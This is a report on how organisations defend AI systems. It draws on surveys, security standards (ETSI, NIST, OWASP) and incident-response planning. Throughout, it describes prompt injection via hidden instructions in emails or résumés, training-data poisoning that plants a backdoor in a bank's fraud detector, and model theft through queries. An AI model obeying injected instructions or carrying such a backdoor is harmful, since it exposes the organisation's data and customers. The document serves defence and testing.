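Defending a model takes some knowledge of both machine learning and security, and few people have both. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with AI, in at least 26 countries. Of these, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 35% about security and 29% about attacks on models. Only 17% said they knew about all three. The researchers recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attack, so typical practitioners may know less.

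Before mentioning any particular attack, the researchers asked participants to describe their most pressing security challenges in their own words. They then sorted the answers by subject, and one answer could count under several.

| Subject of the concern | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Data, including leaks, sensitive records and sharing | 52 |
| Ordinary security, such as access control | 35 |
| Attacks on models | 21 |
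| Security within the organisation, such as convincing managers of the risks | 20 |
| Privacy, including compliance with the law | 16 |
| Ordinary machine-learning problems | 10 |

This is useful support for the ranking in the vendor surveys, because nobody gave these participants a list of threats to choose from. But the support is only rough, because some people wrote just "data security", which could mean a leak, poor-quality data or even poisoning.

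Few participants had experience with attacks on AI. About 17% had seen somebody get round an AI system, but only five people described an attack on a model. Two of those cases involved image-recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In the most detailed case, a partner company's employees were labelling training data and sabotaged the work, stalling or mislabelling the data because they felt threatened by automation.

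Participants who knew more about attacks on models tended to worry more about them. Learning about the attacks may reveal a real danger, but people who already worry may also be more likely to study the subject.

Some practitioners also confuse attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw their machine-learning systems and mark where an attacker might strike. When asked about backdoors, one participant thought of a malicious software library rather than hidden behaviour in a model. Another began to discuss evasion but ended up talking about access keys.

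The confusion can hide gaps in protection. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned an ordinary defence such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned a measure that would hinder an attack on a model, but they had often introduced it for another reason, such as improving accuracy through retraining. A company could drop such a measure to save money if it doesn't know that the measure protects it.

These practitioners took a broader view of machine learning systems than many academic researchers do. Most described the model as one part of a longer process, and six described several uses of machine learning or several connected processes. This view is useful because attackers often come in through the software around a model, but it made threats harder for some participants to describe precisely.

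In a later study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) examined whether professional background affects concern about attacks on models. They surveyed 12 professionals online, some of whom they had recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. They found a statistical link between concern and education or work experience in security, but no such link for education or work experience in machine learning.

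That contrast is weak. The usual threshold for a statistical link is a p-value below 0.05. The p-values were 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work, compared with 0.056 and 0.101 for the two measures of machine-learning background. With 12 people, one different answer could move a result across the threshold. The researchers also made six such comparisons, which increases the chance that at least one link is a coincidence.

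Kakkad and colleagues also tested a way to teach the subject. They gave 15 students, most of them specialising in information security, two practical challenges, each limited to 15 minutes. In the harder one, students fed false examples to a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified orders for a popular cookie. Afterwards, more of them thought that machine learning and security were related. The study had no comparison group and measured the students' opinions, not their ability to defend a model.

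Recent figures on missing skills can mislead. Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026) covers a September survey of 209 security professionals by O'Reilly, a publisher that sells technical training. Only 7% reported no skills gap, but the most common wish was to get more out of the AI tools they already had. A team could close that gap in using AI for defence without learning anything about attacks on models.

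The same survey found the usual order of concerns, with 49% naming leaks through commercial AI tools among their main worries and 11% naming prompt injection. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly thinks the 11% is too low. He points to research in which about one résumé in 100 contained hidden text meant to fool AI. At that rate, a company that receives 5,000 applications a year would see about 50 attempts.

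### Old tools for new systems

Security teams mostly protect AI with tools and processes they already have. In summer 2026, the security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked over 300 security professionals how their organisations secured AI. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) lists general-purpose security tools and processes as the most common answer, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, controls that organisations had built themselves, and finally specialised AI security products.

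The parts that turn a model into an agent were the least likely to have their own security controls. In an email assistant, these parts are the messages and files the model reads while it works, the account it uses to open them, and the software that connects it to the mailbox. An attack like EchoLeak arrives in a message and uses the account's access to do damage.

Respondents did worry about these parts. Their two most common worries were the data an agent works with and the agent's identity. The worry about data may mean that security staff fear prompt injection more than some surveys suggest, because injected text is part of what an agent reads. But an agent also reads confidential files, so respondents who chose this answer might equally have been thinking of a leak.

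A part without a dedicated control may still be protected. For example, an existing access-control system may limit what the agent's account can open. Zeltser recommends checking whether a current tool covers the part before buying another. He and Yu also publish a catalogue of AI security products.

The most detailed recent figures come from IANS, which sells advice to security teams, and the recruitment firm Artico Search. They surveyed 113 chief information security officers in April and May 2026. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) gives these shares:

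| Measure | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Separate AI policy | 66% |
| Register of approved AI tools | 60% |
| Web filters or similar tools against unauthorised AI sites | 56% |
| Prompt logging and monitoring | 31% |
| Data-loss rules for AI | 28% |
| Regular audits of the AI inventory | 23% |
| Detection of and defences against prompt injection | 19% |
| AI-specific adversarial testing | 16% |
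| Filters on the model's output | 15% |

With 113 respondents, chance alone could move most of these figures by seven to nine percentage points, even in a random sample. The gap between policies and technical measures is much larger. Most organisations have rules for staff and a way to block websites, but these mainly address careless use of AI. Far fewer have measures that would still help once an approved assistant has read a malicious email.

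A shortage of money and staff may be part of the reason. The security company Proofpoint (2026) surveyed 1,600 security chiefs, 100 in each of 16 countries, and reports that 79% must manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise. The word "proportional" makes the figure hard to interpret, because a chief whose budget rose by 20% could agree if the work had grown by 30%.

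TechCentral.ie reports that about 86% of the same chiefs considered their controls adequate for the risks of AI, online software and modern work patterns, yet more than 75% feared that employees were using AI in ways that could expose sensitive data. At least 61% must therefore have held both views. They may regard some leaks as unavoidable, or they may have found it easy to agree that their controls were "adequate".

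Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026) reports a survey in which only 15% of security and technology chiefs were "very confident" that their existing tools could protect AI. That figure leaves out any who were only fairly confident. The survey was by NetFoundry, which sells secure connections for AI systems and so benefits from doubts about existing tools.

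People who run these systems tend to be less confident than their managers. The security vendor Heimdal surveyed 1,000 IT professionals and reported, in a press release carried by TechRound, that 29% of senior executives in the US thought their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who managed it. The gap was smaller in the UK, at 18% to 11%. The security training organisation SANS (2026) found that half of leaders believed a formal AI programme existed, while practitioners disagreed.

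The leaders aren't necessarily wrong, since a technician may not know about a programme elsewhere in the company. But IANS and Proofpoint surveyed only security chiefs, so their figures on controls could easily be too favourable.

### An inventory

A team can't protect an AI system that it doesn't know about. The 60% of organisations with a register of approved tools have only a partial inventory, because the register won't include unapproved tools. In a case like the Vercel breach, a register helps only if somebody compares it with the tools that staff actually connect.

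Few organisations keep track of the accounts that AI systems use. According to IANS, 21% have a dedicated inventory of "non-human identities", meaning accounts and keys that belong to software rather than people. Only 14% include them in regular access reviews. Without those reviews, an AI agent's account could keep access to a folder long after the project that needed it ends.

Claims to know about every AI system deserve some doubt. Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) describes a survey of more than 650 senior security leaders, carried out with the security vendor ArmorCode. In the survey, 90% claimed to have visibility of their AI and 59% confirmed or suspected that staff used unapproved AI, so at least 49% must have given both answers. Some may have found unapproved AI because they were looking for it, but those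 who only suspected it can't have had a full view.

Comprehensive AI policies seem to help. In O'Reilly's survey, 17% of respondents at companies with a comprehensive policy described unapproved use as widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic one. Basic policies did little better than no policy. Companies that write thorough policies probably also train staff and provide approved tools, so the policy itself may not account for the whole difference.

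### An owner

When nobody is responsible for an AI system, each team can reasonably assume that another team is protecting it. Four of the 15 practitioners in Bieringer and colleagues' interviews considered someone else, such as a client or another team, responsible for dealing with attacks on models.

Many organisations still haven't settled who is mainly responsible for AI security decisions. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, the security chief or central security leadership had this role at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared responsibility with no main owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided.

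Respondents whose organisations hadn't decided who was responsible were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI system as those whose security chief was responsible. Only about 40 of the just over 300 respondents were in the undecided group. An organisation that has barely started with AI might have nobody responsible and no controls, without one causing the other.

IANS (2026) found a similar pattern in security chiefs' expectations. Among those who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 74% reported clear ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. Similarly, 80% of the optimists said senior leaders understood AI risk at least fairly well, compared with 48% of the pessimists. Each security chief answered all of these questions, so a general tendency to answer positively could also produce this pattern.

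Ownership matters most when a system has to be switched off. A sales team may pay for an email assistant while IT runs it and an outside supplier provides the model. If the assistant starts forwarding price lists, the person on duty needs to know who can disconnect it. In O'Reilly's survey, the top worry about agents was that they had too many permissions or no obvious owner.

### Logs

Records of an AI system's activity are useful only if an analyst can reconstruct an attack from them. Kumar and colleagues called machine-learning systems "illegible" to security analysts. They proposed that developers carry out the attacks that would harm the organisation most, then check whether the records let someone trace each event back to the attack.

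A security team could send its own email assistant a message with a harmless hidden instruction to open a certain web page, then have an analyst who doesn't know about the test examine the logs. If the logs show only that the assistant opened the page, the analyst can't tell whether an employee or an email prompted it. The logs also need to record which messages the assistant had just read.

Most organisations would probably fail this test, because only 31% in the IANS survey logged and monitored prompts. Only 29% regularly reviewed device or network logs for signs of AI use. More than a third of respondents in NetFoundry's survey struggled to monitor what their agents did.

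### Tests

Adversarial testing shows whether an organisation's controls work, but only 29% of organisations in IANS's survey had ever tested their AI systems this way. In the same survey, 74% of AI environments drew data from external sources through connectors or plug-ins. If each security chief described one environment, at least 45% of organisations had connected AI to outside sources without any adversarial testing.

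Organisations also need to test more than once. Only 16% listed adversarial testing among their controls, compared with 29% who had ever done it. If everyone in the first group is also in the second, nearly half of the organisations that had tested did not make it a regular practice. A further 37% told IANS that testing wasn't currently a priority.

Test results can become outdated when suppliers update their models or companies add new connections. Suppose a company tests its assistant in January with 100 emails containing injected instructions, and the assistant follows the instructions in two. The supplier releases a new model in March, and the assistant now follows them in nine. The company will notice the change only if it repeats the test. Adrian Sanabria, an adviser at IANS, recommends running such tests automatically each time a system changes, as developers already do with ordinary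 code.

Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) describes AutoRedTeamer, a system from the researcher Koyejo's laboratory that automatically selects attacks for testing AI systems. It reduced computing costs by 42 to 58% compared with simpler methods and found a wider range of weaknesses. Koyejo advises organisations with few resources to start with automated tests and use human testers only for high-stakes systems. But tests that reuse a fixed set of old attacks make systems look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt.

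A company that rents its model can still test its own application, even though it may not be able to examine the weights. For example, it can check whether a malicious document makes the assistant open the wrong file. That test covers the permissions and connections that the company controls.

### A response plan

An ordinary incident plan works fairly well when an email hijacks an assistant. The team disconnects the assistant from the mailbox, revokes its access tokens, looks for other copies of the email and checks what data left. If the logs are good enough, these steps closely resemble the response to a stolen password.

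A poisoned model is harder to deal with. Suppose a bank's investigators find that 40 fraudulent payments went to the same six accounts, and that the bank's fraud detector rated all 40 payments safe. Somebody may have poisoned the training data, or the detector may be bad at recognising a new type of fraud.

Kumar and colleagues list the steps that an incident team follows for ordinary software and the questions that machine learning raises at each step. The table applies these steps and questions to this bank.

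| Step | Ransomware on office computers | Suspected poisoning of the fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the attack | The ransom note confirms it | Wrong scores could be an attack or a fault |
| Find what it affected | Trace the connected machines | Trace past decisions and every system that uses the scores |
| Contain it | Disconnect the machines | Switching off the detector leaves payments unchecked |
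| Find the cause | Examine the disks and network logs | Examine the model, training data, past inputs and surrounding software |
| Repair it | Reinstall clean software | Find the bad data and retrain |
| Return to normal | Restore a backup | Show that the new model works and the hidden behaviour has gone |

The plan's first step is difficult. One participant in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues described a model that got worse after one family of malware dominated its training data. A badly configured filter was the cause, though it looked like poisoning. The bank may have to begin an expensive investigation without knowing whether there was an attacker.

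The bank can quickly block the six known accounts, but the poisoned detector may also approve payments to other accounts that nobody has identified. If the detector normally screens 50,000 payments a day and sends the 500 most suspicious to staff, switching it off would mean that staff could still check only 1% of payments, without their best way of choosing which ones.

An older version of the detector might replace it temporarily, if the bank has kept one from before the poison entered the training data. Otherwise the bank needs simple rules, such as holding large payments to new recipients. Those rules will delay some honest customers' payments, so the bank should decide in advance who may accept those delays.

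The investigators then need evidence that an ordinary plan may not have required anyone to save. To find the source of the poisoned data, they need the exact data used to train each version of the model and a record of who changed that data. To find the earlier victims, they need the payments the detector scored and the scores it gave. If the bank rents the detector, the supplier may hold most of this evidence, and the bank can get it quickly only if the contract gives the bank that right.

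Retraining doesn't help if the bad records remain in the data. The bank can remove the ones it has found and test the new model on payments to the six accounts, but it can't test for a trigger that nobody has identified. Kumar and colleagues also warn that a replacement may share the old model's weakness, because an attack designed for one model often works on another. Microsoft dealt with Tay by suspending it, but a bank can't stop screening payments indefinitely.

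A general recovery plan may bring back a poisoned model. *AI Defense Matrix* (Zeltser and Yu, 2026) lists only a "generic platform restore" under recovery for the platforms on which AI runs. If the backup includes the poisoned model, the restore will reinstall its backdoor.

The October 2026 US guidance covers agents, whereas this detector only scores payments. The bank can still prepare without solving backdoor detection. It can save each version of the model with its training data, write the fallback rules and name the person who may switch the detector off. It can then run the fallback alongside the working detector for an afternoon to see how many payments the rules hold up and whether staff can cope.

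## Do security standards cover attacks on models?

Security standards have begun to cover attacks on models, but they give little guidance on how to test the defences. The main European standard, published in December 2025, requires controls that could limit all three of the attacks described below. However, it mentions prompt injection only in its introduction and never names model theft. A company could meet the standard without knowing how often an injected instruction would succeed against its own assistant. The US equivalents were still drafts in late 2026.

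### How a standard reaches the budget

Most security standards are voluntary until a customer writes one into a contract or a law refers to it. Once a company has to show that it complies, an auditor asks for evidence that it meets each requirement, such as an inventory of its AI systems. If the inventory is missing, the auditor records a finding with a deadline, which the security chief can use to ask for funding. A security chief who wants funding to test for prompt injection won't have a finding like this to point to unless the standard requires the test.

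There is little evidence for the last step, that audits lead to funding. Several executives told Moore and colleagues that compliance was the most reliable argument for funding, but those interviews date from 2015 and didn't cover AI. No published study seems to have compared spending on audited and unaudited AI controls. Audits may also discourage extra effort. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that rewards and penalties for compliance may not encourage organisations to go beyond the minimum.

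### Adding AI to existing standards

NIST is extending documents that security teams already use. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) proposes priorities among those outcomes for organisations that use AI. It assumes the organisation already has a security programme. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI, so attacks on models are only part of its subject.

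A profile helps a company decide which outcomes matter most, while a control overlay is more like a list of tasks, adapting controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, for generative AI (such as assistants), predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

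This approach lets a company reuse its staff, software and audits. If it already reviews who can open which files, it can add the assistant's account to that review. The danger is that a company could report having a control that doesn't protect the assistant. For example, it could truthfully say that it validates input because its web forms reject impossible dates, although its assistant reads any email that arrives. An overlay would have to explain what input validation means for a language model, and there is no complete answer for current models.

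Both projects are behind their original schedules, or nearly so. NIST announced the overlays in August 2025, and *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) described them as practical measures for systems ranging from language models to predictive tools. NIST aimed to publish the first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. It released an annotated outline in January 2026, and its project page still listed nothing newer at the start of December.

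That outline covers predictive AI, such as a fraud detector. The overlays for assistants and agents, which are the most relevant to prompt injection, have not yet reached the outline stage.

The comment period for the Cyber AI Profile ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later that year. It held three working sessions in April and May, but in November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in the names of both projects, and attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026. Documents published before then keep their old names.

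### Writing new standards

The European standards body ETSI has gone further with *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, which sets out 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. ETSI first published the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard builds on guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies and on a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

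The ETSI standard marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". An auditor can fail a company for ignoring a requirement but not for ignoring a recommendation. For example, developers and operators must test a system's security, but hiring independent testers is only recommended. A company's duties also depend on its role. A company that runs an assistant on a rented model is a "system operator", and if it adapts the model, it is a "developer" as well. The EU AI Act's security duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so most companies that adopt the ETSI standard before then will do so by choice or under a contract.

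The Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It contains 243 control objectives in 18 areas, and labels them with the threats they address, including poisoning and model theft. It builds on the alliance's older matrix for cloud computing, so a company that already uses the cloud matrix has a shorter route to an AI audit.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, ranks risks but doesn't set requirements. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition of its top ten for language-model applications. Its separate list for agents, published in December 2025, starts with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue doesn't set requirements either, but a team can use it to plan a test.

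| Document | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Priorities within an existing framework | Preliminary draft of December 2025, comments under review in November 2026 |
| NIST SP 800-53 overlays | Existing controls adapted to five uses of AI | Outline of one overlay, January 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requirements and recommendations | European standard since December 2025 |
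| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix | Control objectives for audits | Published July 2025 |
| OWASP list for language models | Ten ranked risks with advice | 2025 edition |
| OWASP list for agents | Ten ranked risks with advice | Published December 2025 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attacks and countermeasures | Updated regularly, including in August 2026 |

These documents overlap on purpose. ETSI (2025) published a guide with worked examples for meeting its requirements, and the guide's references include ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models. A reader who follows those references will find prompt injection covered there. But ETSI classes them as helpful reading, so a company can conform to the standard without opening them.

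### Three attacks, traced through the text

The table compares the ETSI standard with OWASP's 2025 list for language models.

| Threat | Document | Names the threat? | Requires a control? | Explains how to test the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | ETSI | Only in the introduction | Yes, in general terms | Requires security testing but gives no method |
| Prompt injection | OWASP | Yes, in first place | No, it gives advice | Recommends simulated attacks, with no pass mark |
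| Poisoning | ETSI | Yes, for training data | Yes, mainly record-keeping | Recommends monitoring but gives no method |
| Poisoning | OWASP | Yes, in fourth place | No, it gives advice | Recommends adversarial testing, with no pass mark |
| Model theft | ETSI | No, but it mentions reverse engineering | Yes, "proportionate" protection and limits on queries | Recommends checking the model's outputs but gives no method |
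| Model theft | OWASP | Only within "Unbounded Consumption" | No, it gives advice | No |

ETSI's requirements on prompt injection are broad. Developers and operators must design a system to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines as specially crafted inputs that make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes. An email with hidden instructions fits that definition. Developers and operators must also limit the system to the permissions its function requires and assess the risk of granting them.

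The rule on permissions is probably the most useful, but the manufacturer's sales assistant could satisfy it and still have all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two warns against combining, because it needed all its original permissions to do its job. The company would have to narrow the assistant's function to make it safer, and the standard leaves that decision to the company's own risk assessment.

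ETSI also recommends that companies consider AI-specific attacks when they analyse threats. Its examples are poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). The last two reveal private information. The examples don't include prompt injection, so a company that used them as its checklist would examine two ways for training data to leak but might never consider an email containing malicious instructions.

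ETSI notes that developers are likely to discover poisoning only after training, "if at all". It requires them to document where public training data came from and how they used it, and recommends recording the web address and date of each source. If a researcher later reports that a site was poisoned, the developer can check whether it used that site, but the records don't help before then.

ETSI's definition of poisoning covers only training data, so it would not cover false bank details in a folder that an assistant searches. Other requirements in the standard may help. Companies must track, authenticate and control versions of their AI assets, and "data custodians" are responsible for the integrity of any data an AI system needs to function. It is hard to predict whether an auditor would apply these requirements to an ordinary folder of supplier details.

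To prevent model theft, the standard requires proportionate protection where a model's weights could be confidential. Developers that offer outsiders an API must also control attacks through it, and ETSI gives the example of limiting how fast anyone can query the model. Such a limit does little to stop someone copying the model through 25,000 accounts. Developers should also check that the model's answers don't let anyone reverse engineer it, which would apply to the lender whose exact probabilities revealed its scoring model in three queries.

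OWASP's older list had a separate entry for model theft. The 2025 list moved copying a model through queries into "Unbounded Consumption", which is mainly about excessive use. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025), which maps its own categories to both OWASP and ATLAS, pairs that entry with the ATLAS technique for denial of service. A team that relied on this pairing could easily overlook model copying while preparing for system overload.

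### What would count as enough?

*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still lists AI security standards as work to be done. It argues that a standard has to specify which components need protection, what threatens them, and what protection is adequate in each context. ETSI's text covers the components best and adequacy worst. It lets operators choose controls according to cost and their risk tolerance, so a company could decide that a defence against prompt injection is too expensive and still comply.

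That flexibility is sensible for a standard that covers both a restaurant's booking chatbot and a bank's payment agent. But an auditor can check little beyond whether the company made a decision and wrote it down.

The testing rules have the same weakness. ETSI requires tests before a developer releases a system and before an operator deploys it, but doesn't specify how many attacks to try, whether testers should adapt them, or how many may succeed. Suppose two companies test the same assistant. One tries 20 prompt injections copied from the internet, and none succeed. The other hires testers who rewrite each failed attempt, and 12 of their 20 attacks succeed. Both companies have carried out a test, but the first company's results look better because its test was weaker.

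ETSI planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on assessing whether a system meets the standard. According to techUK, it was still in development in January 2026. That month, ETSI (2026) published a method for automated, continuous assessment, arguing that a single audit is no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. Continuous checks would help when a supplier replaces its model after the audit, but they would still need a good test.

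The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning argues that benchmarks can't measure AI security, and points out that software security moved over 30 years from testing finished programs towards standards for how developers work. This is a good reason not to certify a model as secure for passing a fixed test, but a weaker reason to leave testing methods out of a standard, since a company can require good development practices and also record how many adapted attacks got through.

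### An audit of three older frameworks

Madhavan and colleagues tried to quantify the gaps. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Four industry experts then reviewed the findings. The team identified 136 security concerns.

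For each concern, the researchers scored probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and impact from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). They then calculated:

Risk score = probability × impact

Risk Severity Index = sum of the risk scores / number of concerns

Suppose a framework has two concerns. One would seldom cause harm, but the harm would be catastrophic (2 × 4 = 8). The other is likely to cause harm, but the harm would be negligible (4 × 1 = 4). The index is the average of the two scores, 6. If the researchers find a third concern that is unlikely and negligible (1 × 1 = 1), the index falls to about 4.3. The framework's score improves even though it has more faults, because the index measures the average risk per concern, not the total risk.

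Three other measures cover different aspects of the gaps. The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage concerns risks that a framework leaves unresolved, the Attack Vector Potential Index concerns its exposure to attack, and the Root Cause Vulnerability Score concerns the reasons for its weaknesses, such as vague instructions. The main results were:

| Framework | Main result |
|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed |
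| ICO toolkit | 80% of high-risk concerns unresolved |
| ALTAI | Highest attack index, at 0.51 |

The two percentages may not be comparable, because Madhavan and colleagues describe one as a share of identified risks and the other as a share of high-risk concerns. They also report more decimal places than their method justifies, since 69.23% could be nine out of 13 or 18 out of 26.

The results depend heavily on the researchers' judgement, so another team could read the same sentences and produce noticeably different numbers. The researchers agreed closely on whether a concern existed, with scores of 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled differences in their coding by discussion. But those scores don't show that they agreed on probability or impact. Changing the probability of one critical concern from "occasional" to "likely" raises its risk score from 9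 to 12.

What the audit could find also depended on its definition of a concern, which covers any recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written, "potentially leading to unauthorized access or the exposure of sensitive data". A missing defence against the poisoning of a fraud detector fits that definition poorly, although the impact scale includes corrupted data. So even a study motivated partly by attacks on models defined its problem largely in terms of data exposure.

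The choice of documents may be a bigger limitation. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three is mainly a security standard, but they object that organisations use them as if they were. NIST's framework refers readers to the separate Cybersecurity Framework for security risks, so some of its gaps are deliberate. There is also little to compare the 136 concerns with. An earlier study they cite found 148 issues in three ordinary digital compliance standards, which suggests that a careful reader can find many faults in almost any standard. The audit ended before ETSI and NIST published the documents described above, so its percentages don't apply to them.

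### Does compliance give false assurance?

Madhavan and colleagues argue that focusing on compliance can give an organisation a false sense of security. This is plausible for prompt injection. A board that hears its AI assistant "meets the European standard" may assume that someone has shown the assistant can resist malicious emails, when the company has only shown that it ran a test. But the audit examined only the wording of frameworks, so it can't show how often organisations that followed them were misled.

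Defenders of compliance can reply that most organisations have a more basic problem with access controls. Nearly all the organisations with an AI breach in IBM's study lacked proper ones for AI. ETSI's rules on permissions and inventories would also have been relevant to the Vercel breach, where an employee gave an outside AI tool every permission it requested. Such a company would gain more from following an imperfect standard than from waiting for a better one.

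IBM's figures don't show how many of the breached organisations had passed an audit, and even that number could mislead. Suppose compliance with a standard reduces a firm's yearly chance of an AI breach from 10% to 2%. The table shows what would happen among 1,000 firms as more of them complied.

| Compliant firms | Breaches at compliant firms | Breaches at other firms | Share of breaches at compliant firms |
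|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 80 | 5% |
| 800 | 16 | 20 | 44% |

In the second case, complying with the standard prevented four out of five breaches at the firms that did so, and the total fell from 84 to 36. But a newspaper could report that nearly half the victims had complied, and readers might wrongly conclude that compliance was worthless. A fair test would compare breach rates at similar firms with and without the standard, and count manipulated models as well as leaks.

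The two positions are about different failures. Basic controls stop an intruder from using an open account and limit what a hijacked assistant can reach. A company is most likely to be falsely assured when it has those controls and assumes they also stop the hijacking. ETSI warns that a higher risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. A security chief could pass that warning on by telling the board which attacks the testers tried, whether they adapted those attacks and how many succeeded.

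## How can the gap be measured?

An organisation can measure how well its AI systems withstand attacks much more easily than it can judge whether it spends enough on defending them. In a few weeks, a security team can list its controls, attack them and count how many attacks its monitoring detects. The right share of the budget, however, depends on how often real attacks happen and what they cost. For attacks on models, those numbers are so uncertain that a very wide range of budgets is defensible.

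Four measures cover these questions:

| Measure | Calculation | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority gap | A threat's share of attention or money, minus its share of expected loss | Budgets, incident rates and costs | The loss estimates may be little better than guesses |
| Coverage gap | Relevant assets and security tasks without a working control, as a share of all relevant ones | An inventory, a list of controls and test results | A trivial gap counts as much as a serious one |
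| Attack success rate | Successful test attacks, as a share of those tried | Repeated adversarial tests | Weak test attacks make a system look safe |
| Detection rate | Planted attacks that monitoring notices, as a share of those planted | Harmless attacks that the analysts don't expect | Real attackers may hide better than testers |

Madhavan and colleagues' indices score the wording of frameworks, so they can't stand in for any of these.

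### A grid of things to protect

To calculate a coverage gap, an organisation needs a list of everything that ought to have a control. The AI Defense Matrix, a free grid by Zeltser and Yu, provides one. Its rows are eight classes of AI asset, and its columns are the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, from "govern" to "recover". Each of the 48 cells contains a suggested control. For example, the "protect" cell for data that a model reads while it works lists defences against prompt injection, and the "respond" cell for agents' accounts lists revoking their credentials.

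A security team marks each cell as covered, partial or absent, and skips rows for assets it doesn't have. The last column below shows these marks for the manufacturer whose sales staff use a rented email assistant. The row names come from a newer version of the grid in Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI*.

| Asset class | What it includes | Does the manufacturer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI workload platforms | Servers that train or run models | No |
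| AI coding and orchestration tools | Agent software, plug-ins and system prompts | Yes |
| AI-generated code | Programs that AI tools write | No |
| AI traffic | Prompts and tool calls on their way to and from AI services | Yes |
| AI model | Weights, and models rented from a supplier | Yes |
| Training data | Data for training and fine-tuning | No |
| Runtime AI data | Prompts, retrieved documents and agents' memory | Yes |
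| AI agent identities | Agents' accounts, keys and permissions | Yes |

The grid leaves out employees' use of AI tools. Zeltser and Yu assign this use to Yu's older Cyber Defense Matrix because it mostly needs the controls companies already apply to people and software. A company could therefore fill all 48 cells and still have staff pasting customer records into a public chatbot, one of the most common worries in the surveys. A company has to fill in both grids to compare its protection against data exposure with its protection against attacks on models.

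### Where the products are

Zeltser and Yu's catalogue listed 239 AI security products when Zeltser analysed it. He counts one "coverage claim" for each cell a product covers, and all but 16 of the products cover more than one cell.

| Function | Coverage in the catalogue |
|---|---|
| Govern | Among the least covered |
| Identify | 202 claims |
| Protect | 312 claims |
| Detect | 302 claims |
| Respond | Nine products |
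| Recover | Two products |

The products are just as unevenly spread over the assets. Runtime AI data has 244 claims and orchestration tools have 212, followed by agent identities with 142 and the model itself with 116. Almost half of the products cover the same cell, protecting runtime AI data, which is the cell that includes defences against prompt injection. More than a quarter of the cells have no product.

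Zeltser's explanation is that software does much of the work of finding and protecting assets, while responding and recovering depend more on people. He and Yu searched specifically for response and recovery products and found mostly announcements, promised features and ordinary recovery tools with an AI label. Governing also consists largely of human decisions, and the catalogue excludes general governance software.

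An organisation may still be able to protect an asset when the catalogue has an empty cell for it. The manufacturer has a control without buying anything if a named employee can disconnect the assistant and has practised doing it. But a team that builds its defences by buying products could easily neglect responding and recovering, which make up a third of the grid.

A crowded cell isn't necessarily well protected either. Zeltser says he and Yu use AI tools to check vendors' claims against public sources. This gives some protection against empty marketing, but it doesn't show that a product stops attacks. In addition, about a third of the claims concern something other than the product's main purpose.

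### Asking people or scanning systems

A survey can show whether a company has a policy, an owner and a plan, but respondents may believe a control is on when nobody has switched it on. Software that scans a company's systems can check the settings directly. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses such scans of more than 1,200 organisations' live cloud environments, made in the second quarter of 2026. All the organisations were using Orca's scanning platform, and Orca gains when the results look bad because it sells that platform.

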